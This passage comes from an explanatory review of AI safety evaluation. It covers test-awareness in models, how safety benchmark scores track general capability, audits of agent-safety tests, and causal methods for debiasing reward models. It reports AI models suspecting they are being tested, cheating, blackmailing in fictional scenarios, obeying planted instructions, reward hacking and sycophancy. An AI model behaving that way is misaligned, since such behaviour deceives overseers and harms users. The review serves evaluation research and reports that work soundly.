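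Deckenbach and colleagues recommend making tests more like ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI by taking real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and having a new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The new model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested about as often as models do in actual use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

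The simulated replies also predicted changes in behaviour better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Among types of misconduct whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming nothing would change. For one kind of cheating, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently.

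Ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to blackmail someone or sabotage an experiment, so developers have to construct situations to study such behaviour. The features that make these situations useful as tests may also help the model recognise them as tests.

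## General capability behind safety scores

A model can also do better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. A larger network trained on more text learns more facts, so it repeats fewer of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and people find its answers more useful. More training computation (compute) therefore increases general capability, which can raise scores on some safety tests even if developers haven't changed their safety training (*compute → general capability → safety score*).

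In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as progress in safety. To find out which tests allow this, they correlated dozens of safety measures with a single capability score.

### Reducing twelve benchmarks to one score

They started with a table B that had a row for each language model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and tests of common sense and medical knowledge. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they found the table's first principal component, which is the set of weights w (with squares adding up to 1) that makes the weighted sum of a model's results vary as much as possible from model to model. That sum is the capability score of model i:

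capability score(i) = Σ_j B_ij · w_j

If the 12 columns were identical, every weight would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, and the score would rank models exactly as a plain average does. With real data, a benchmark gets more weight the more closely it correlates with the others. In a reply under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, one of the researchers says they expect a plain average to give very similar results. Among chat models, scores ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

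This one score captured 70.8% of the variation in the table for 26 chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models. It followed training compute closely, with a rank correlation of 0.965 among the base models.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern, with a single dimension dominating benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17. The group also combines 41 benchmarks into a single capability index.

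A principal component also absorbs noise specific to individual benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) therefore uses factor analysis, in which factors reflect only the variation that benchmarks share. It chooses the number of factors by parallel analysis, which compares the strength of each component with what random data would produce. The first component had a strength of 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79, and the second had 0.91 against 1.57, so the paper kept only one factor. Even a factor this strong may not reflect a single hidden cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that release dates alone can produce high correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

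### Which safety tests followed capability in 2024

Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model, then computed each test's rank correlation with the capability score across models. They give correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787, and they call anything below 40% low. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college admission exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

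| Test (chat models, 2024) | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejects common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Answers 80 multi-turn questions in a way a judge model likes | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
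| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids US stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids biased answers | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
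| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the tests here that come closest to measuring agreement with human preferences, followed capability about as closely as mathematics tests did. Two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, correlated with the capability score at 80.7% and 61.5%, and both were part of that score. This is unsurprising, since voters want correct and useful answers, but it means that a rise in either MT-Bench or Arena scores is weak evidence that a model has learned better values.

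The exact figures are uncertain. If the 26 chat models were independent observations, the 95% interval around Arena's 62.1% would run from about 30% to 80%. Arena also had no ratings for some of these models. A correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences between models are. MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, so a developer could not have gained or lost much on that test by adding compute.

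A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse. WMDP's scoring makes this almost inevitable, because it counts correct answers about dangerous subjects against the model. The scoring doesn't explain the negative correlation for sycophancy, where greater capability could hide progress. If a developer trains a larger model that is also better at resisting users' opinions, the two effects might cancel out and leave the score unchanged.

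Two measures of the same property can differ completely in how much they depend on ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better, which splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, while one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.05. Across chat models, doing well on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with MMLU accuracy, compared with 20.1% for doing well on the square root of the first part alone.

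### Does the correlation belong to the test or to the models?

In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a commenter objected that the correlations between capability and safety scores describe how AI has developed and reveal little about the tests. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have probably had more safety training (*capability ← release date → safety training → safety score*). Choosing models with unusual safety treatment could also lower a test's correlation with capability. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and benchmarks, but defended them as a starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow.

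The results for base models partly answer the objection. Base models have had no training as assistants, so later improvements in that training can't explain why the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 69.7% among them, or ETHICS at 70.3%. On other tests, the correlation clearly depended on training. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −79.2% among base models and only −31.4% among chat models. For ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. These tests are exceptions to Ren and colleagues' statement that their findings generally don't change much between the two groups.

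The post concludes from the correlations that if a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, safety researchers should leave it to others and work on problems that scale won't solve. This advice depends on past correlations continuing to hold, and the post notes that TruthfulQA seemed to depend less on scale among weaker models. It also depends on the test capturing the property that matters. A model that knows the truth can still deceive people, so high scores on a test of misconceptions don't show that deception will disappear with scale.

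The figures date from 2024, and the most capable models in the analysis were open ones such as Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. These figures are weak evidence about current models, or about differences among models of similar ability.

### The 2026 audit of agent-safety tests

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety tests for models that act as agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents have done and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers 18 models on the other three tests.

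The table shows five of the 18. The three safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. GPQA consists of difficult graduate-level science questions.

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 30.4% |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 50.3% |
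| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 28.0% |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 44.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, but it labelled nearly every harmless record unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of that score may reflect incompetence. Incompetence can't fully explain the score, though, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse on GPQA and still completed far more of the harmful work.

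The tests cover different behaviour, so these differences don't make any of them invalid, but a developer could easily choose a different model depending on which safety score they used. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports similar disagreement for newer models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm but followed every planted instruction on AgentDojo, while Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. Across four tests, agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the 0.25 that unrelated rankings would give on average. However, one of the four tests could contribute almost nothing to this result, because ten of the 11 models in the calculation had identical scores on it.

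A small set of models can easily produce an apparent conflict between two kinds of safety. Wang and colleagues first thought they had found a trade-off because, among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

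The researchers measured capability as the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, and compared it with behaviour outside the four tests. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on 40 retail tasks involving a simulated user. It correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more capable models tended to behave worse there. The gap between these correlations was large and persisted when the researchers left out any one developer.

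The −0.44 correlation is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and after the researchers added 19 models the correlation was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. That change could also be due to chance. The data don't settle whether more capable models are generally more likely to resort to blackmail. All the behaviour also took place in invented scenarios.

The researchers also looked for a common factor behind the three safety scores, MMLU and GPQA. The first principal component of the rankings explained 40.8% of the variation, but parallel analysis retained no factor. They conclude that 18 models are too few to support claims about underlying structure. The result therefore neither supports nor rules out a single general "safety" factor.

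Low statistical power also limits the audit's other negative results. After adjustment for capability, none of the three safety scores significantly predicted success on the retail tasks. But a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, and only a roughly 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. Wang and colleagues planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and call all their analyses exploratory.

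One strong adjusted correlation, +0.72, was between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT prompts. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that their results agree on that behaviour, but not that either test measures safety in general.

### Several models from one developer

Most of these calculations treat each model as a separate observation, although models from the same developer often share training data, methods and safety policies. Ren and colleagues analyzed 26 chat models from eight developers, and eight of the models were versions of Qwen 1.5.

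Suppose one company makes five large models and trains them carefully to refuse harmful requests, while another makes five small ones and does little safety training. Capability and safety scores will correlate strongly across the ten models, even if making a model larger has no effect on its safety score at either company. The developer is a common cause of both (*capability ← developer → safety training → safety score*), and the ten models provide only two independent observations of it.

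In Wang and colleagues' larger set of models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks differed by developer. It was +0.71 within Anthropic's models and +0.59 within OpenAI's, but −0.90 within Qwen's and −1.00 within Mistral's. Each group contained only four to eight models, so none of these figures is precise, but the average over six developers was close to zero (−0.14). Models with similar capability could also score very differently on avoiding blackmail and leaks. o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

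An analyst can reduce the problem by treating each model family as the unit of analysis. *CogBattery* (2026), a study of 54 models in 23 families, does this by resampling whole families to calculate uncertainty and by testing predictions on families left out of the fit. The author who replied to the commenter suggested calculating correlations only among models trained in similar ways, or even within one family. This removes many differences between developers but leaves very few models to compare.

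### What adjusting for capability removes

If capability inflates safety scores, subtracting its effect seems an obvious remedy. For a test T, safety in actual use S and capability C, the correlation between T and S after adjustment is

r(T, S | C) = (r_TS − r_TC · r_SC) / √((1 − r_TC²)(1 − r_SC²))

Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version of this adjustment. Suppose a test correlates with safety in use at 0.6, and both correlate with capability at 0.75. Adjusting for capability reduces the first correlation to 0.09, so someone who already knew the models' capability would learn little more about their safety from the test. The test is still a useful guide to safety, because models that score higher on it tend to be safer.

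Some safe behaviour requires ability. A model can't refuse a disguised request for a dangerous recipe unless it recognises what the recipe makes. The following invented models all receive the same dangerous requests.

| Model | Requests it recognises as dangerous | Share of those it refuses | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Large | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Large, with weaker safety training | 90% | 80% | 72% |

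Capability explains the whole difference between the first two models, so a perfect adjustment would give them equal safety scores, even though the small one answers half of the dangerous requests and the large one answers a tenth. Capability is a mediator in this comparison, and removing its effect removes a true benefit of the larger model. The adjustment does help with the narrower question of whether a developer's safety training made a difference. It would correctly place the third model 18 points below the second.

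The unadjusted score is also a flawed measure of risk, because a more capable model may give fewer dangerous answers but make each one more useful to somebody planning an attack. Ren and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that overall risk falls as models become more capable, even if properties such as truthfulness improve.

Adjusting for general capability can also remove too little of its effect. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge rather than skill with tools, so models with matching scores can still differ in the abilities an agent needs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with the question format inflates some models' MMLU scores, which adds further error.

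A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test valid either, since random scores would also correlate weakly with it. Of the several ways to score R-Judge's results, the share of harmless records recognised had the weakest correlation with MMLU, at +0.16, but a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score on that measure. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are right. F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76, but a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

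A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the safety of one model before and after applying a training method. Both versions start from the same compute and pretraining, and the developer can measure any change in capability separately. Ren and colleagues doubt that a convention of making this comparison would last, because researchers have ignored similar conventions once a test became popular. They prefer tests that exclude capability by design, as calibration error does. For agents, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* recommends comparing safety at equal success on harmless tasks, so that a model can't look safe by failing or refusing everything.

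## Reward models built to separate causes from correlates

Developers can also try to repair the reward model so that its score depends on what makes an answer good, not on what usually accompanies good answers. Tien and colleagues showed in 2022 why this is hard. Their reward models for simulated robots predicted held-out comparisons well, but robots trained with them failed, and the researchers varied the models' inputs to find the cause.

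In one task, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. The reward model also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and how fast the joints were turning, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features because they have no effect on the true reward. The reward model ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but an arm trained on its scores reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin. High speed was associated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and spinning took the arm to speeds far outside the range in those data.

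Removing the distractors drastically improved the arm's performance, but it didn't help in the feeding task. There, the reward model had misjudged a feature that does matter, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, so a list of relevant features would not have been enough.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of a hidden cause, because the researchers withheld information about the food from the reward model while the preferences still depended on it. The robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, and it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward, with the same restricted view, succeeded 99% of the time, so the failures came from withholding the information from the reward model.

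The preferences in these tasks came from a formula, so the researchers knew which features caused them, but nobody has such a formula for the quality of a chatbot's answer.

### Splitting the representation

CausalRM is an attempt to make the reward model find the causes by itself. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start with a language model that turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding h, a long list of numbers. An encoder converts h into a causal part z^c of 128 numbers and a non-causal part z^nc of 512. Four requirements shape the split:

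- The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in z^c alone, and it has to predict the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry model.
- A decoder has to rebuild h from the two parts together, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.
- Each part pays a penalty for the information it carries, measured by how far its distribution departs from a standard normal one.
- An adversarial head tries to predict the raters' choices from z^nc. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of its training signal on the way back to the encoder, so the head learns to predict the choices while the encoder learns to prevent it.

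The encoder minimises

L_pref + λ₁ KL(z^c) + λ₂ L_rec + λ₃ KL(z^nc) − λ₄ L_adv

where L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss, the KL terms are the information penalties, L_rec is the decoder's error and L_adv is the adversarial head's error.

This objective doesn't obviously separate causes from correlates. The adversarial head removes from the non-causal part anything that predicts the raters' choices. If length predicts those choices in the training data, the encoder has to take length out of the non-causal part, and the decoder's need to rebuild h then favours storing it in the causal part. Only the information penalty works against this, and it can't distinguish length from correctness. (The adversary that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used had a different job, which was to keep a recorded purpose out of the features that set the reward.)

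The results are still better than this argument suggests. The researchers trained one set of reward models on mathematics solutions and another on HH-RLHF. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two others designed to learn better representations, GoalRM and InfoRM. The table shows the percentage of pairs each ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Mathematics, same source | Mathematics, other sets | Dialogue, same source | Dialogue, other sets | Dialogue, prefix test |
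|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 70.6 |

CausalRM scored about two points higher than the standard model on ordinary data, and its lead was slightly larger on other data sets. These sets are a weak test of reliance on correlates, because nobody checked which correlations no longer hold in them. The mathematics sets are also evidently easier than the training source, since every reward model did much better on them.

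In the more informative prefix test, the researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, the phrase marked the preferred answer in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, it appeared equally often before both kinds of answer. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model lost 11.4 points and CausalRM lost 1.7.

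The adversarial head accounts for only part of this robustness. CausalRM's accuracy on the prefix test fell to 67.3% without the head, but to 46.0% without the two information penalties. A fixed phrase is an unusually simple correlate, so the result may not carry over to one spread through the whole text.

CausalRM's scores also varied less with length than those of two methods designed specifically to correct for length. The most direct evidence that it responds to a real cause comes from an experiment on the final answers to mathematics problems. When the researchers replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the working unchanged, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. When they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, it rose in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7%. Both edits make the answer disagree with the working, so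 a reward model that responded only to the mismatch would not have lowered its score after one edit and raised it after the other.

Language models trained on CausalRM's scores solved 74.0% of problems from the training source, compared with 72.5% for GoalRM and 67.8% for the standard reward model. The model trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0%, because it learned to leave out the final answer in the required format.

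### Rewriting one attribute of an answer

To test whether a reward model favours long answers, an experimenter can have a language model rewrite an answer at a different length and then compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. But the rewriter usually changes other things too. RATE (Reber et al., 2024) addresses this by rewriting twice.

In a hypothetical example, a long answer with typing errors scores 5.0. The rewriter shortens it and also corrects the errors, and the result scores 5.1, so length seems to make almost no difference. RATE then has the rewriter turn the short version back into a long one, which scores 5.6. Neither rewritten version contains errors, so the 0.5 difference between them reflects length. The 0.6 gained by correcting the errors is in both scores and cancels out. This works only if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both versions. It fails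 if, for example, lengthening the answer adds a new fact. RATE only measures effects, so a developer who dislikes the result still has to change the reward model.

RATE requires someone to name the attribute. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose attributes. This explainer reads two answers that a reward model has scored and describes behaviours that might account for the difference in scores. Another language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers trained the explainer to favour passing proposals over failing ones.

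This two-way test gives some of the protection of a double rewrite, because a rewriter that improves every text would make the removals fail. But it is not very strict, since a quarter of proposals would pass if rewriting moved scores up or down at random. For FsfairX, an open reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's proposals passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. The pass rate for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes was 21.1%, no better than chance.

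He and colleagues examined 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six behaviours that seemed to raise scores without improving the answer. These include padding, polished language, repeating the user's circumstances and overly assertive wording. To correct the reward models, they used GPT-4o to insert such behaviours into rejected answers, left the preferred answers unchanged, and trained the models on these pairs. As a control, they trained the same reward models on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

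| Reward model and extra training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX, ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX, targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral, none | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral, ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral, targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
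| Skywork 1.7B, none | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork 1.7B, ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork 1.7B, targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The targeted pairs considerably improved the two older reward models, FsfairX and RM-Mistral, with little loss of general ability. But ordinary pairs alone produced at least 60% of each gain on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial tricks. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the improvement in the two older models. Skywork, the newest of the three, barely changed.

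The rewriting shows that a behaviour raises the reward model's score, but not whether it should. The researchers left that decision to a language model, GPT-5.5, which filtered the list of suspected biases. One of the six behaviours is adding a numerical statement of uncertainty. A reward model should ignore the number if it is made up, but a well-founded one is useful to the reader.

### Setting neurons to their typical values

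In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) change a reward model's internal activity while it scores an answer, without changing its weights, because retraining is expensive. They choose five features beforehand: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they measure how strongly each neuron's activity correlates with each feature, and select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the model later scores an answer, they hold these neurons at their median values.

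The aim is to estimate what the scores would be if the two answers were alike in these features, as the length regression on AlpacaEval also tries to do. The researchers treat the selected neurons as mediators between the answer and its score, but they select them by correlation, so a neuron that responds to useful detail could be included because detailed answers are longer.

RM-Bench is a good test because it varies style separately from correctness. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy part and the plainer style in the hard part. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both. The researchers compared their method with a fixed length penalty and with a regression that estimates length's contribution to the score and subtracts it.

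| Reward model and correction | Easy part | Hard part | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 41.0 | 68.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 32.8 | 68.9% |
| GRM, length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 2.6 | 68.9% |
| GRM, neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% | 38.6 | 68.6% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 38.6 | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 22.8 | 73.0% |
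| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | −20.4 | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.9 | 71.2% |

As Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, their method avoids the large losses that the length corrections cause on the easy part, but mostly because it changes so little. It narrowed the gap by 2.4 points for GRM and widened it by 1.3 for FsfairX. The regression nearly closed GRM's gap, but it overcorrected FsfairX so much that it did better when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy hardly shows these changes because it averages over both parts.

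The method seems to work somewhat better for labelling training data. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained Llama 3 8B on those choices. With GRM, holding the neurons at their medians raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. With FsfairX, the gains were under two percentage points.

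### Biases that remain in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models, including the one that led the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard, and an older one based on DeBERTa. The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a wrong answer of about the same length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times as many words. A model that rewards only correctness should score the padded answer above the wrong one as often as it does the short correct answer.

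All five reward models failed this test. The DeBERTa model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it so heavily that they more often chose a wrong answer over a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, which Fein and colleagues suggest can create the opposite bias.

The reward models also penalized hedging. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two versions of the same wrong answer, every reward model scored the confident one higher. He and colleagues, however, list a form of expressed doubt among the tricks that raise scores. Both findings may be right for the reward models tested, but together they mean that "uncertainty" can't simply go on a list of features to ignore.

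To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues collect pairs of answers that differ in one feature and average the reward model's internal activity for each kind. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then remove that direction from the activity h for every new answer:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

This reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. After the correction for uncertainty, the reward models still preferred the direct version where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but preferred the hedged version where they had ranked them incorrectly.

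The correction did not work well on two other biases: sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, and a preference for or against the writing style of particular language models. The second could contribute to the favouritism between related models described earlier. Fein and colleagues suspect that such features are entangled with signs of quality, so no single direction captures them. Developers can therefore most easily remove the biases that are easiest to describe, such as length bias.

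### Reasons from raters and records of the confounder

If the comparisons don't reveal what caused a choice, the rater might. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give their reward model a short reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ. The reward model splits its representation φ of a robot's behaviour into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

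φ_reason = ((φ · ψ) / |ψ|²) ψ,  φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Only the first part may explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to the rewards of both behaviours in a pair.

One test of the method used a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking up and blue for placing, and the test reversed these colours. All the reward models were at least 94% accurate on the original colours. After the reversal, an ordinary reward model trained on both tasks got 60% of comparisons right for picking up and 82% for placing, while the stricter version with reasons got 82% and 94%. Adding the reasons only as an extra prediction task made little difference (62% and 80%). With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking up was still 78%.

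In the tests with camera images, a reward model trained only on the picking-up task was right 16.7% of the time after the reversal, so it had mostly learned to choose by colour. Training on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised accuracy to 53.3% without any reasons. Adding reasons raised it to 96.0%.

These reasons were true by construction because the researchers generated both the preferences and the explanations. People's explanations may be wrong or incomplete, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. A true explanation can also leave out the confounder. In the jargon example, an expert might explain a choice by saying "because it uses the correct terms". This identifies jargon as the cause but doesn't reveal that the rater is an expert.

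Causal DPO starts from the confounder instead. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, modify direct preference optimisation for cases where the data record a variable u that influences both prompts and verdicts. In HH-RLHF, u is the worker's task, helpfulness or harmlessness. In a data set of Reddit posts, it is which of 18 forums a post came from. The preference they want is

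P(y preferred to y′ | do(x, y, y′)) = Σ_u P(y preferred to y′ | x, y, y′, u) P(u)

where "do" means that somebody sets the prompt and the answers instead of letting u influence them. For the jargon example, this is the calculation that gives 55%. It is valid only if u includes every confounder, which Le and colleagues state as an assumption. An unrecorded profession or purpose would still distort the result.

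A further problem is that their training procedure inserts different values of u into each prompt but keeps the same recorded winner. The formula requires the verdict that raters with each value of u would have given, which may differ. In the jargon example, the company would train on the same comparisons twice, once marked "expert" and once marked "layperson". Jargon would win 70% of the time in both, so the average would still be 70%, the figure the adjustment should correct. Le and colleagues report better results than ordinary DPO, but removal of confounding by this loss alone can't explain the improvement.

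Using the formula correctly would not work for HH-RLHF either, because the sum requires judgments that the dataset lacks, such as which answer to a provocation is more helpful.

### What "causal" means in these methods

The methods differ in what somebody has to supply, and in who decides that a feature should not count.

| Method | What has to be named in advance | Who decides what should not count |
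|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | Nothing | Nobody; the split depends on the preference labels |
| RATE | The attribute to rewrite | Nobody; it only measures an effect |
| RewardExplainer | Nothing | A language model |
| Neurons held at their medians | Five features of style | The researchers |
| Removing a direction | Each bias, with contrasting pairs | The researchers |
| Reasons from raters | The cause of a choice | The rater |
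| Causal DPO | The confounder, recorded for each comparison | The researchers |

Rewriting an answer or changing a neuron is an intervention, so it can show what causes a reward model's score, but not what causes the raters' choices, because no rater judges the altered answer. To learn what causes those choices, a developer would have to show the rewritten answers to people, as *JudgmentBench* did when it reversed the lengths of legal documents.

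CausalRM makes the more ambitious claim, since it tries to recover the causes of human preference from the comparisons alone. In general this is impossible, even with unlimited data. Suppose answers vary in correctness c and confidence of tone t, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. Define two mixtures of them:

u = (c + t)/√2,  v = (c − t)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal, and they determine c and t. An encoder that stores u and v can therefore reconstruct every text as accurately as one that stores c and t, and it fits the same assumed distribution, so unlabelled text can't show which pair is the natural one.

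Preference labels narrow the choice of how to split the representation, but only by favouring whatever predicts the labels, and they can't separate features that always occur together. A hidden confounder also makes the labels themselves misleading. In the jargon example, jargon does affect verdicts, so it would be correct to include it in the causal part. The error is in how much weight jargon gets, and splitting the representation doesn't change that.

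Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causes from observed preferences alone remains an open problem, but they prove that the causes can be recovered under stronger conditions. Their theorem assumes data from several environments in which the irrelevant features vary while the relation between the causes and the reward stays fixed. If the learned causal part has the same distribution in every environment, it can't depend on the irrelevant features, because their variation would change that distribution. If it also fully predicts the reward and the true causes contain nothing superfluous, it must contain the same information as those causes.

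CausalRM's training doesn't meet these conditions, because its loss neither distinguishes environments nor requires the causal part to be the same across them. Collecting data from several environments would not be enough for the jargon example, because the theorem assumes a fixed relation between an answer and its reward, and in that example the relation changes with who is judging.

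## Estimating or bounding the effect of a variable nobody measured

Causal DPO needs a record of the confounder, and the theorem behind CausalRM needs data from several environments. Statisticians who study medical or social data often have neither. They have tried to infer a hidden common cause from many recorded variables, to correct for it with imperfect proxies, to avoid its bias by using a random change that it can't influence, and to calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result.

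### Inferring the hidden cause from many recorded ones

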